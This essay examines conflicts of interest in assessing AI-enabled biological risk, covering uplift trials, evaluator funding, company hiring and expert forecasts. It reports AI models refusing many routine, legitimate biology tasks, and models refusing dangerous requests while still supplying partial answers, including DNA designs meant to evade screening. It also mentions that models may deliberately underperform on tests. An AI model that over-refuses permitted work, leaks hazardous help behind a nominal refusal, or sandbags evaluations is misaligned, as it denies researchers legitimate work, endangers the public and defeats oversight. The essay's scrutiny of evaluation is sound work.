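A trial like this one would produce a non-significant result at least 95 percent of the time if AI made no difference, and 64 percent of the time if AI doubled the odds. The non-significant result therefore favors "no difference" over "doubled" by only about 1.5 to 1, and over "tripled" by about 3.5 to 1. The trial is fairly good evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence against a moderate one, which matches the researchers' own conclusion.

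It also concerned only novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask better questions and recognize bad answers. Most of the specialists Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled attackers than about beginners. No published trial has tested how much AI helps experts in a laboratory.

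The funders' fears also bear on whether to trust the report. Sentinel Bio exists to prevent catastrophic pandemics, and it helped pay for a study that made one route to them look less likely. This is evidence against the idea that worried funders bury reassuring results, though it would be stronger if Sentinel Bio had been the only funder, because the companies behind the Frontier Model Forum, another funder, had reason to welcome reassurance. The mix of funders is a strength of the trial, because no single result would have pleased all of them.

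An inconclusive result doesn't necessarily hurt evaluators either, because they have a stake in keeping the question open, whichever answer they expect. The reflections METR published call for similar trials about twice a year, ideally run by an expanded Active Site. The first trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $400,000 for the Virology Capabilities Test. There is still a good case for repeating the trial, because researchers now know how well novices do without AI and can recruit enough people to detect a moderate effect.

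### Tasks, models and headlines

Bias can still enter through design choices that no statistical test would reveal. The Active Site trial gave novices a stocked laboratory and separated the work into tasks, which spared them some of the hardest parts of a real attack. It also gave them only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40 percent of those with AI never showed a model a picture of their work, so AI may have looked less useful than it would be to someone determined. Researchers could defend changing only the choice that works against the result they expect, whether they expect a high risk or a low one.

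The choice of models causes a different problem. Four leading models came out during the trial, so anyone who disliked the results could say that the tested models were obsolete. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adds that a model may recognize a test and deliberately do worse. Either objection could be correct, but someone who raises them after every reassuring trial, and never after an alarming one, has made their view impossible to test. They could avoid this by saying beforehand what result from which model would change their mind.

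Researchers have the most freedom when they choose a study's headline. Active Site could truthfully have announced from the same data that people with AI did slightly worse, that they did better on almost every step, or that there was no significant difference. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* leads with the lack of a significant advantage and then describes a positive trend. That order is fair because the researchers had chosen the main measure in advance.

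Scale AI was less restrained. On its web page for the study by Zhang and colleagues, it says that language models "significantly empower novices" and describes a substantial narrowing of the barrier to expert-level biological knowledge. The word "knowledge" keeps this accurate, but a hurried reader could easily miss that the study involved no laboratory work. The paper's title is more careful because it includes the phrase "in silico", which means on a computer.

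### The critics' interests

Critics of this research have stakes too. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 paper by Aidan Peppin and 12 colleagues, argued that a claim of danger needs both a plausible account of how AI would lead to an attack and sound tests of each step. They judged the existing studies too speculative or too weak in method to meet this standard. Peppin and two co-authors, Nick Frosst and Sara Hooker, worked for Cohere, a company that lets people download some of its models. The risk of biological attacks is one of the main arguments for restricting such releases, so Cohere stood to benefit if readers found the evidence weak.

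Yet their criticism was largely correct when they made it. The most-cited early experiment had no control group, as its critics had already shown, and the RAND and OpenAI trials had found no significant effect. Several of the other authors worked at universities and had no obvious product to protect. The paper also called for better research, which could have produced results that hurt Cohere. Its description of the evidence is less accurate now, because the studies by SecureBio, Scale AI and Anthropic came later. Weak evidence of a danger also doesn't show that the danger is small, which matters to anyone deciding whether to release a model they can never withdraw.

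The 2023 essay clearly opposed a ban on open models, and that position may have made its judgment of the research harsher. But anyone can check whether an experiment had a control group, and a member of the research team confirmed that theirs had none. In the discussion that followed, a co-founder of a company that uses AI to design drugs praised the essay but still leaned toward banning powerful open models until more information was available. This went somewhat against the co-founder's interest, since a drug-design company could well want access to such models.

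The essay's author had suggested paying critics to take part in the research. For example, before a trial began, an open-model developer and a biosecurity foundation could agree on the tasks, models, number of participants and wording of the main conclusion, then share the cost. Neither could later complain about a design it had approved, and each would have said publicly what result it would accept as evidence against its position.

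## Biosecurity staff who join AI companies and evaluators those companies pay

Even a trial that both sides approved would need specialists to run it and explain the results, and many people with the right knowledge now work for AI companies or take money from them. Nobody has published a complete count of these biosecurity specialists. The evidence consists of job advertisements, announced appointments and a few public resignations.

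### What the jobs pay

In early 2026 OpenAI was offering up to $455,000 a year for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, according to The Jerusalem Post. *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?* (Konrad, 2026) described a more senior opening at OpenAI for someone who would "make decisive calls on technical trade-offs within the bio risk domain." In July, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported 32 openings at Anthropic for people to stop users from using its models for weapons, fraud or cybercrime.

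| Company | Job | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research lead, chemical and biological risk | $460,000 or more, plus equity |
| OpenAI | Researcher, biological and chemical risks | Up to $455,000 in early 2026; $295,000 to $445,000 in July |
| Anthropic | Threat intelligence manager for chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons | $375,000 to $455,000 |
| Anthropic | Biological safety research scientist | $300,000 |
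| Anthropic | Policy manager, chemical weapons and explosives | $245,000 to $285,000 |

By comparison, the maximum salary on the main US federal pay scale is just under $200,000, and a new postdoctoral researcher on a standard NIH fellowship earns a little over $60,000. A young biologist could earn roughly five to seven times as much at OpenAI as on the fellowship, excluding any shares.

The pay is high partly because few people understand both AI and biological weapons, and it doesn't show that companies are buying opinions. The threat intelligence job appeared on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, and members of that movement often rank engineered pandemics and advanced AI among the worst dangers facing humanity. Some of the alarm among company staff is therefore probably due to companies recruiting people who were already worried.

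### People who moved

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that governs OpenAI, has hired people from both the company and grantmaking. Taylor announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, would run its AI resilience program, which includes biosecurity. Jacob Trefethen became its head of life sciences after overseeing more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Yonadav Shavit, who had worked on national security policy at OpenAI, also moved to the foundation.

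Other specialists have moved between funders and nonprofits without joining an AI company. Yassif recommended about $40 million in biosecurity grants while at Open Philanthropy, then became a vice president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and stepped down at the end of 2025.

These moves show how closely the organizations are connected, but judging whether a new job changed someone's mind requires knowing their views before and after. When the government requested comments on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan, then at MIT, asked for standards that included rigorous testing of models before release and checks on customers' identities. Anjali Gopal later joined Anthropic, which tests its models before release and verifies the life scientists to whom it gives looser filters. If Gopal defended those practices today, the job would be a poor explanation,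 because Gopal held that view before taking it. It would be stronger evidence of the job's influence if Gopal now thought that companies could do all this voluntarily, without government standards.

People who leave can speak more freely, though they often talk about something other than biology. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. The team's work included defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* quotes his warning that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, not only from AI or bioweapons. The American Bazaar quotes him as saying he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions."

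That criticism of how people at Anthropic behave may be important, but it isn't evidence that the company's estimates of biological risk were too low or too high. Sharma also joined Anthropic soon after finishing a doctorate in machine learning, so he had little earlier work on biological risk to compare with his later views.

A public resignation also brings rewards, which complicates its value as a statement against interest. Fortune (2026) reports that Sharma's post drew about a million views in two days. Jan Leike's 2024 post on leaving OpenAI, which complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," drew 6.1 million. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor with reason to welcome the criticism. Someone who resigns quietly gives up the same salary without this attention, but outsiders don't learn what that person thought.

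### How the job can pull both ways

Shortly before a release, a specialist at an AI company has reasons to find the model safe enough. Colleagues have worked on it for months, customers are waiting, and the specialist may own shares. Loyalty may influence the specialist more than the shares do. If a one-month delay lowered the company's value by 1 percent, an employee with $1 million in shares would lose $10,000, which is small next to the salaries above. In the experiment with the fictional company, agents paid a flat fee favored their own side about as much as agents who stood to profit.

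On the other hand, alarm about biological risk brings a safety team more staff and influence, and it can make the company's model look powerful. A specialist who has spent a career on biological weapons would also be reluctant to conclude that the subject is unimportant.

Some AI company jobs involve both supporting biology and reducing its risks. The role of *National Security Policy Lead, Biotech* at Anthropic includes biosecurity work and developing strategies for using AI to make American biotechnology more competitive. The person must also turn the company's research into "meaningful contributions to public debates." OpenAI wanted a policy manager to reduce biological and chemical risks without needlessly restricting useful research. Combining these duties is sensible, because good policy has to account for the benefits of biology. But when someone in such a job speaks publicly, listeners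 can't easily tell which duty is behind the opinion.

New employees also learn things outsiders don't know, which can give them good reasons to change their views. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) explains that the company withholds details that could help people get around its safeguards. A skeptic who joins might become worried after seeing a model solve a problem that used to defeat beginners, while an alarmed specialist might become less worried after seeing how often the model's advice fails in a laboratory. To outsiders, both would seem to have adopted the company's position.

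The best way to tell whether company staff's views reflect evidence or loyalty would be to compare them with the views of people who have seen the same results but work for someone else, such as government testers. Outside evaluators are another such group, except that the companies often pay them.

### The SecureBio grant

SecureBio, which developed the Virology Capabilities Test, has two divisions. Its AI division evaluates companies' models, and its Detection division looks for new outbreaks by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. Nobody has to decide in advance which pathogens to look for, so this method could catch an engineered one that isn't on any list.

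In August 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio's Detection division $17.2 million while its AI division was evaluating OpenAI's models. The grant is more than four times the $4 million that Open Philanthropy lists for SecureBio's general support. SecureBio plans to use the money to cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a useful result from fourteen days to three, and to collect nasal swabs in three more cities.

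Jeff Kaufman, who works on detection at SecureBio, has described how the grant came about. In May 2025 he met Shavit, who was still at OpenAI and was thinking about how to prepare for models that could seriously help someone start a pandemic. When Kaufman shared his notes with his team, their main reaction was "maybe start with not making models that can do that?" He thought this was largely fair, but that other companies would continue even if OpenAI stopped, so the world needed better defenses either way. Shavit introduced him to Zaremba, and the discussions continued after Shavit and Zaremba moved to the foundation.

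The foundation is legally separate from the company, but their interests are closely tied. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026) describes the foundation as the parent organization that governs OpenAI. Granted AI, which sells software for grant applicants, puts the foundation's share of the company at 26 percent, and Kaufman notes that the two boards are almost identical. If OpenAI's value rose by $100 billion, the foundation's stake would gain about $26 billion, slightly more than its total pledges to curing diseases and AI resilience. An evaluation that seriously hurt OpenAI would therefore also reduce the value of the donor's stake.

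### A critical report while the grant was pending

Kaufman's best evidence that the money did not influence the AI division is the division's report on GPT-5.5. OpenAI paid for the work, and SecureBio had access to two early versions of the model from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. By then SecureBio and the foundation had been discussing the grant for months, with encouraging signs but no decision, and the division's leaders knew about the talks.

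The evaluators found that the model would often refuse a dangerous task and then do part of it anyway. It might decline, offer a supposedly safer alternative, and include information that answered the original question. On one planning task it refused in every attempt but still scored points because its alternative met many of the requirements. In a test of designing DNA fragments that get past sellers' checks, it refused fully or in part 23 percent of the time, but even then it usually submitted a partly correct answer. Kaufman called this the team's biggest concern and described the safeguards on those tests as illusory. SecureBio published the report while still waiting for the foundation's answer.

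An evaluator willing to bury bad news for a donor would probably not have published this report, so its publication is good evidence against deliberate suppression, at least on that occasion. It is much weaker evidence against Kaufman's greater worry, "a subtle drift towards being more generous" without anyone asking for it. A slightly too generous evaluator would also have published the report, perhaps with gentler wording.

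The report's wording fits either possibility. Its opening summary calls the model's refusals "relatively robust," although it adds that changes in wording could weaken them and that the model's potential to help experts plan remains a critical concern. Only the detailed results mention that refusals sometimes contained part of the answer. The evaluators may have softened the summary without noticing, or they may equally have thought the finding too narrow to include, since three experts had also spent about 22 hours questioning the models and found them generally cautious. Nobody can tell which from one report, and SecureBio's staff might not be able to tell either.

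SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* raises the same difficulty. It reports that OpenAI's next flagship model refused 66 percent of high-risk requests, while the best models refuse more than 90 percent. The result is embarrassing for OpenAI, and SecureBio included it in a short public summary. But it appears near the end, without further criticism, and the next paragraph thanks OpenAI for the chance to test the model.

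Drift is therefore more likely to show in an evaluator's written conclusions than in its scores. Once the questions and grading rules are fixed, an evaluator has little discretion over a refusal rate, but it has a lot over whether to call 66 percent alarming. The forensic psychologists also showed more bias on the test that gave them more discretion. One could check for drift by removing the company names from several evaluators' results and asking other specialists to write the conclusions. If SecureBio's conclusions were consistently milder than the specialists' only for OpenAI, that would be evidence of bias. If they were milder for every company, the cause might be SecureBio's dependence on the industry or a more relaxed view of the risk.

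### What the rules can prevent

SecureBio's rules protect well against open pressure. The grant can pay only for detection, and it does not limit what anyone at SecureBio may research or publish. The two divisions have separate leaders, budgets and goals. According to Kaufman, Shavit insisted that the foundation did not want to influence the AI division, and asked to review SecureBio's policies to make sure they were strong enough.

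SecureBio accepts no payment that depends on an evaluation's result, and it discloses in each public report whether a company paid. Developers see the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavorable findings. SecureBio also keeps some of its test questions private so that a company can't train a model to pass. These rules build on a standard that SecureBio helped write with other evaluators. It is reasonable for evaluators to start by writing their own rules in a new field, but auditors and virologists have also done this, and outsiders had good reason to want a say in those rules.

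A restricted grant can't remove every incentive. If the foundation pays for detection, SecureBio can spend more of its unrestricted money elsewhere, so the AI division could benefit indirectly. Staff in that division may also want their colleagues to get another grant, even with separate budgets. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out a stricter policy. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, charges companies for evaluations but refuses grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also doesn't let employees evaluate companies in which they have a financial interest. Read literally, Apollo's policy might allow money from a legally separate foundation, but it seems meant to guard against ties like the one between OpenAI and its foundation.

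Kaufman points out that when a company pays for its own evaluation, as is usual, the tie is closer than the one the grant creates, because no wall between divisions separates the evaluators from that money. He is right, and auditors have the same problem. An evaluator that loses one contract also loses its early access to the next model. SecureBio's other clients give it some protection. SecureBio (2026) announced that the European Commission had chosen it to develop tests of biological threats, its second large government contract after one from the United States. It receives money from employees of Anthropic and also evaluates Anthropic's models.

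Evaluators also have an interest in alarm about AI models. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio's AI division tripled its staff in 2025. A team that has grown this fast needs new contracts, and it will find them more easily if governments and companies consider models dangerous. In its announcement of the grant, SecureBio argues that models are improving quickly and that a detection system big enough to protect a whole country would need far more money. The argument may be correct, but a finding that models posed little danger would make both the AI and detection divisions harder to fund.

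Kaufman's openness counts in SecureBio's favor. He wrote that if anyone used the grant to put pressure on the AI division, he would say so publicly and resign if necessary. His largest worry was that OpenAI might use the grant as political cover to avoid more expensive precautions. He asked readers to keep pressing the company to slow down, which few people would do just after receiving $17.2 million from a donor whose company it is. Still, the coin-jar experiments suggest that frank disclosure may not fix a conflict of interest, because readers who admire his honesty may discount SecureBio's judgments too little.

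### Other grants from OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI itself also gave money to NTI in August 2026. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons* reports that the company chose 14 organizations from more than 400 applicants. NTI will study what prevents laboratories and countries from sharing information about biological risks from AI. The company committed $1 million in total, or about $71,000 per organization on average, and NTI's share is not public. Each organization can also receive up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models, which could be worth far more than the cash and give NTI a reason to build its work around OpenAI's products.

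The grant is small for an organization as established as NTI, and there is no sign that it changed NTI's position. Before the grant, NTI's *Risky Business* had called OpenAI's biosecurity measures "a commendable step forward," while adding that the real test would be how they performed. OpenAI may prefer to support groups that find its approach reasonable, which over time would give those groups more staff and influence than harsher critics.

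Many life scientists who could be asked about the dangers of OpenAI's models now have a reason to stay on good terms with its foundation, just as virologists do with NIH. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was completing more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, which covers cybersecurity, model safety and young people as well as biology. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million to create and preserve scientific data, and a North Carolina cancer center announced a $40 million grant the same day. These projects have nothing to do with weapons and may do a lot of good.

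The foundation also intends to support independent testing of AI models. Since it owns about a quarter of OpenAI, it would be paying people to examine its most valuable asset. A pooled fund would weaken this tie. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund that combined money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI with philanthropic donations and originally had an outside manager. Under that arrangement, no single company could reward a friendly evaluator. But all four companies might still prefer evaluators who don't ask for strict regulation. The fund's roughly $10 million is also less than the foundation gave SecureBio alone.

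### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics suspect that AI companies exaggerate biological danger to advertise how powerful their models are. In a 2025 announcement, OpenAI said it expected future models to be able to give novices meaningful help in creating biological threats. It ended the announcement by predicting that safety and security services would "pencil out for investors" and promising to help make that happen. OpenAI later invested in two biodefense startups.

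Axios reports that people criticize Anthropic more than any other AI company for being "too doomsday," but counters that the company is spending money on its beliefs. Anthropic says its job titles name exact dangers because it needs to recruit the right experts. However, the spending on those jobs proves little about its beliefs. At roughly $275,000 each, 32 new employees would cost about $9 million a year. According to the job site that carried Anthropic's *Biological Safety Research Scientist* (2026), investors have put $132 billion into the company, so it could afford these jobs purely for the publicity.

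Blocking customers is more convincing evidence that AI companies are sincere. OpenAI's policy allows it to delay a release or switch off features "even if it disappoints users," and biologists have been disappointed. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested how often AI agents refused biological work. Depending on the model and setup, they refused between 7 and 74 percent of routine tasks, and GPT-5.5's external filters alone blocked 40 percent. Most models refused legitimate research more often than requests the testers had designed to look threatening. LatchBio sells software to biologists, so it would benefit from fewer refusals, but its figures fit the complaints that led Anthropic to rewrite its filters.

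Filters that block paying customers but miss threats are poor advertising, and they look more like the hurried work of worried people. Even so, they may cost a company with hundreds of millions of users little. If biologists brought in 2 percent of its revenue and a quarter of them left, it would lose half a percent, and favorable publicity might well make up for that. Better filters can also reduce the loss. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that a Google model became almost 30 percent more likely to refuse dangerous requests after an update, without refusing more harmless ones.

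Companies have also accepted larger costs. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefense newsletter, cites former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler's observation that Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model despite pressure from investors. Anthropic did so mainly because of the model's skill at hacking, so this is only indirect evidence about biology, but it does show that the company has sometimes given up sales because of a danger it described. However, withholding a model can itself make the model seem powerful, and Anthropic later sold a version with safeguards.

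The marketing theory accounts for companies' statements better than for their models' abilities. OpenAI had evidence of GPT-5.5's ability in biology, because SecureBio found that the model outscored every expert who had taken its virology test. OpenAI paid for that evaluation, but SecureBio has found similar results for models from competing companies. Company leaders also add some qualifications that would be of little use in advertising. Dario Amodei, for example, wrote in January that he would bet against biological attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible, even though he thinks a major attack is a serious risk over several years.

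One way to test the marketing theory is to see whether companies disclose failures. High scores make a model look powerful, whereas refusals that contain the forbidden answer just make its developer look careless. A company that used biological danger mainly as advertising would publicize the scores and keep quiet about the failures. OpenAI let evaluators publish both for GPT-5.5. It would be more informative to know how often companies report such failures when no outside evaluator will.

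### When governments need the same specialists

Axios concludes that specialists are choosing companies over government, so companies are leading the work on safeguards. The White House has lost most of its biosecurity team, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, although the main cause was cuts rather than higher salaries. Moving from companies to government has also been difficult. According to *Five Things*, Collin Burns, an Anthropic researcher, was going to lead the US government's office for evaluating AI, but by early May 2026 he no longer was.

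An official from Anthropic would have brought both knowledge and a possible conflict of interest, particularly if he had kept shares in the company or hoped to return. Governments could require him to sell the shares, but they could not as easily find his knowledge elsewhere, since most people who have studied the strongest models closely did so at the companies that made them.

Governments can also hire outside evaluators, as the United States and the European Commission have done with SecureBio. This gives evaluators income that doesn't depend on pleasing a company. But if OpenAI and the European Commission both rely on SecureBio's tests, any mistake in the tests, or any habit of interpreting the results generously, would affect both the company's safety decision and the regulator's check on it.

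In Britain, the government and AI companies are jointly supporting a biosecurity laboratory, which is a different arrangement. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that the government is putting in £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits and access to models. The companies could provide two-thirds of the laboratory's resources on paper, although credits cost them less than the same amount of cash. Researchers need access to a model to study it, so some cooperation is unavoidable. The laboratory would be more independent if the companies could not withdraw that access after an unwelcome finding.

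Raj Panjabi, who was the top biosecurity official in the Biden White House, wants independent evaluators to attack models before release, instead of relying on what companies choose to disclose. He also wants governments to decide in advance which findings should lead to which actions (Panjabi, 2026, *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*). When H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia in 2023, the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi advised waiting, because his team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would be the trigger, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases.

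Panjabi sits on the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense and promotes one of its recommendations in the article, so he has a stake in the subject's importance. But his method would limit bias in either direction. If officials had already required a model to refuse 90 percent of high-risk requests before release, an evaluator's generous description of a 66 percent score would make no difference. One of his proposed triggers for AI is evidence that someone without advanced training used a model to solve experimental problems that once required an expert's judgment. That is harder to measure than a refusal rate, and a government without its own specialists would have to ask a company, or an evaluator the company pays, whether it had happened.

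## Surveys and forecasts of biological risk compared by group

If a professional stake in biosecurity makes specialists more alarmed, their estimates of biological risk should be higher than those of equally careful people who work on other things. Several studies allow this comparison because researchers asked specialists and superforecasters the same questions. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions.

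Superforecasters don't gain grants, contracts or staff when people fear engineered viruses, so a professional stake could lead specialists to give higher estimates than superforecasters. But specialists could also give higher estimates because they know more, or because people who already feared pandemics chose to work on them. Nobody designed the studies to separate these explanations, so the results can only make each one more or less likely.

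### How far apart the groups are

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on global dangers made forecasts and tried to persuade each other, with bonuses for persuasive arguments. Fourteen of the experts specialized in biological risk, and eight of those were graduate students. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports these median answers:

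| Event | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity in five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Natural pathogen does so | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity in five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogen does so | 1% | 0.85% |
| Engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogen does so | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
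| Expected number of biological attacks killing over 1,000 people by 2050 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Expected number of attacks killing over 100,000 by 2050 | about 0.19 | 0 |
| Expected number of laboratory escapes killing over 1,000 by 2050 | 0.68 | 0.5 |

Experts were more worried than superforecasters about engineered pathogens. On natural pathogens, they were less worried only about one killing 10 percent of humanity. They gave more than twice the superforecasters' odds that a natural pathogen would kill over 1 percent of people, and more than five times the odds that one would nearly wipe out humanity. The largest gap by far was over extinction from an engineered pathogen, which experts considered a hundred times as likely as superforecasters did.

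The median expert expected no attacks that would kill more than 100,000 people, and slightly fewer deadly laboratory escapes than superforecasters did. People with an interest in alarm might be expected to give higher numbers on every question. These forecasts are also hard to reconcile with the experts' much higher estimates of extinction risk. Williams suggests that some participants didn't connect their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes. The experts may also have had in mind something the questions left out, such as an AI that releases a pathogen by itself.

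Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, which supplied the answers about extinction and the death of 10 percent of humanity, so each median is just the fourth-highest answer. Even if the seven had been a random sample of the field, the range from their second-lowest to their second-highest answer would exclude the field's true median about one time in eight.

People also struggle with very small numbers. Readers who discussed the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noticed that members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants. But if it affected experts more than superforecasters, even a much smaller effect could produce a large gap between the two groups'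 forecasts.

The groups' forecasts were much closer in a later study. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters' results were similar.

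*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives an annual risk estimate that rises from 0.15 to 1 percent, and six subject experts and five superforecasters gave similar medians. Their agreement is weaker support than it appears because the estimates are not independent. The Forecasting Research Institute also helped run that survey, and the acknowledgments include Kevin Esvelt, Anjali Gopal, David Manheim and Jassi Pannu, who have all taken public positions on the subject.

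The gap may have shrunk in 2025 because the institute recruited differently. It had found some of its 2022 experts through organizations that work on existential risk, whereas the 2025 group included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and members of an engineering biology consortium. The gap may also have shrunk because the 2025 survey asked about a much smaller disaster. In 2022, too, experts had not given higher estimates than superforecasters for attacks that kill 100,000 people. The two groups may roughly agree about terrible epidemics and disagree only about the end of civilization, where there is the least evidence to base estimates on.

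### Do the specialists know more?

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 tournament questions that had known answers by then, on subjects including bioweapons, AI and climate technology. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, although one would expect the experts to do better if they are more worried because they know more. Accuracy also had no clear relationship with how worried people were about the long run.

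Superforecasters are therefore not obviously the more reliable group. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Superforecasters depend on a reputation for accuracy, which they rarely damage by underestimating the risk of a disaster on short-range questions like these.

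Superforecasters also predicted AI progress less accurately than the experts did. On average, they gave a 9.7 percent chance to the progress AI actually made on four tests, while the experts gave it 24.6 percent. This error matters when superforecasters are used as the unbiased standard for AI and biology, because the biological risk from AI depends on how fast AI improves.

Specialists and superforecasters made a similar mistake in the 2025 survey. Most participants thought AI would not match the top team of virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Specialists who wanted to exaggerate AI's abilities would have predicted an early date. Virologists might have predicted a late date out of pride in their skills, but that can't explain why superforecasters did too.

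After AI passed the virology test, the institute surveyed a different panel, of 77 people, about a slightly broader kind of outbreak in 2028. The median estimate of the risk was still 0.3 percent, although one might have expected it to rise toward 1.5 percent. Because the panel was different, nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. People may also have had good reason to decide that the test measured less than it seemed to. But if specialists decide that each test matters less once a model passes it, their estimates will never respond to progress in AI.

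The later survey also tested whether specialists could predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial with 153 novices. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
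|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Virologists were the least accurate, although they knew the work best. Self-interest doesn't seem to explain their error. A virologist who wanted to defend the profession's standing would say that laboratory work takes years to learn, but the median virologist expected almost a third of beginners to succeed without AI. Virologists also expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, whereas superforecasters expected it to double. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work was when they started.

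With only 17 virologists, this result could still be due to chance. The difference between their forecast for the AI group and everyone else's was not quite statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, superforecasters gave the lowest medians and virologists the highest in more than three-quarters of the samples. The result also concerns a single trial. Still, it gives little support to the idea that specialists' estimates differ because they better understand what beginners can do.

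### Who agrees to forecast a catastrophe

There is better evidence for selection among the experts. About 42 percent of the tournament's 80 experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. The 42 percent covers experts on every subject, so the share among the 14 biorisk experts could be higher or lower. The institute's team told a reader that it had recruited some experts through the movement's online forum. The team presumed that its biorisk experts were more concerned about catastrophes than people at an ordinary global health security conference would be.

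*There is minimal quality data on expert concern*, a post on the same forum, adds that 44 percent of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on existential risks. It recommends a large survey without this bias, which would be difficult to organize because nobody has a list of all biosecurity specialists to sample at random.

Participants also had to be willing to stay for months. A reader of the tournament announcement calculated that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of superforecasters, and suggested that experts who join such tournaments are unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Superforecasters already enjoy forecasting, but a busy virologist may think it worth the time only if they are worried about extinction.

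Participants who gave high estimates of the danger from AI also tended to give high estimates for biology and nuclear war. A biosecurity job gives someone a reason to exaggerate biological danger but no obvious reason to exaggerate nuclear danger, so this pattern suggests a general tendency to worry. Professional stakes could still influence the estimates, since some people work for organizations or donors concerned with all of these dangers.

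Nuclear experts, like specialists in biology, were worried about their own field. They put the chance of human extinction from nuclear war at 0.55 percent, about seven times the superforecasters' estimate. Specialists in both fields may be more worried because they know more about the risks, because fear led them to the subject, or because they want their subject to matter.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters did little to change each other's views in four months of discussion. Their estimates of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens moved further apart, because superforecasters lowered theirs about tenfold while experts raised theirs slightly. This suggests that the groups didn't disagree simply because experts knew more, since discussion should then have brought them closer.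 Karger and colleagues think that people looked for evidence to confirm their views when events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon.

The format may also have been at fault. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the argument by the time they arrived. Another wanted live calls to explore the disagreements. The groups could therefore have had useful knowledge that they failed to share.

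People might also rate a danger higher just because it is their own subject. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on AI risk in a three-round Delphi study, in which participants saw everyone's anonymous answers after each round and could change their own. Participants rated the severity of a risk only if they claimed relevant expertise, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have selected people with heightened concern.

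Participants who rated "weapons and cyberattacks" put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 21 percent on average if nobody adopted new safeguards. That is more than ten times the five-year risk of about 1.5 percent implied by an annual risk of 0.3 percent. The gap doesn't show how much more these experts worried about biology, because the category also included cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe.

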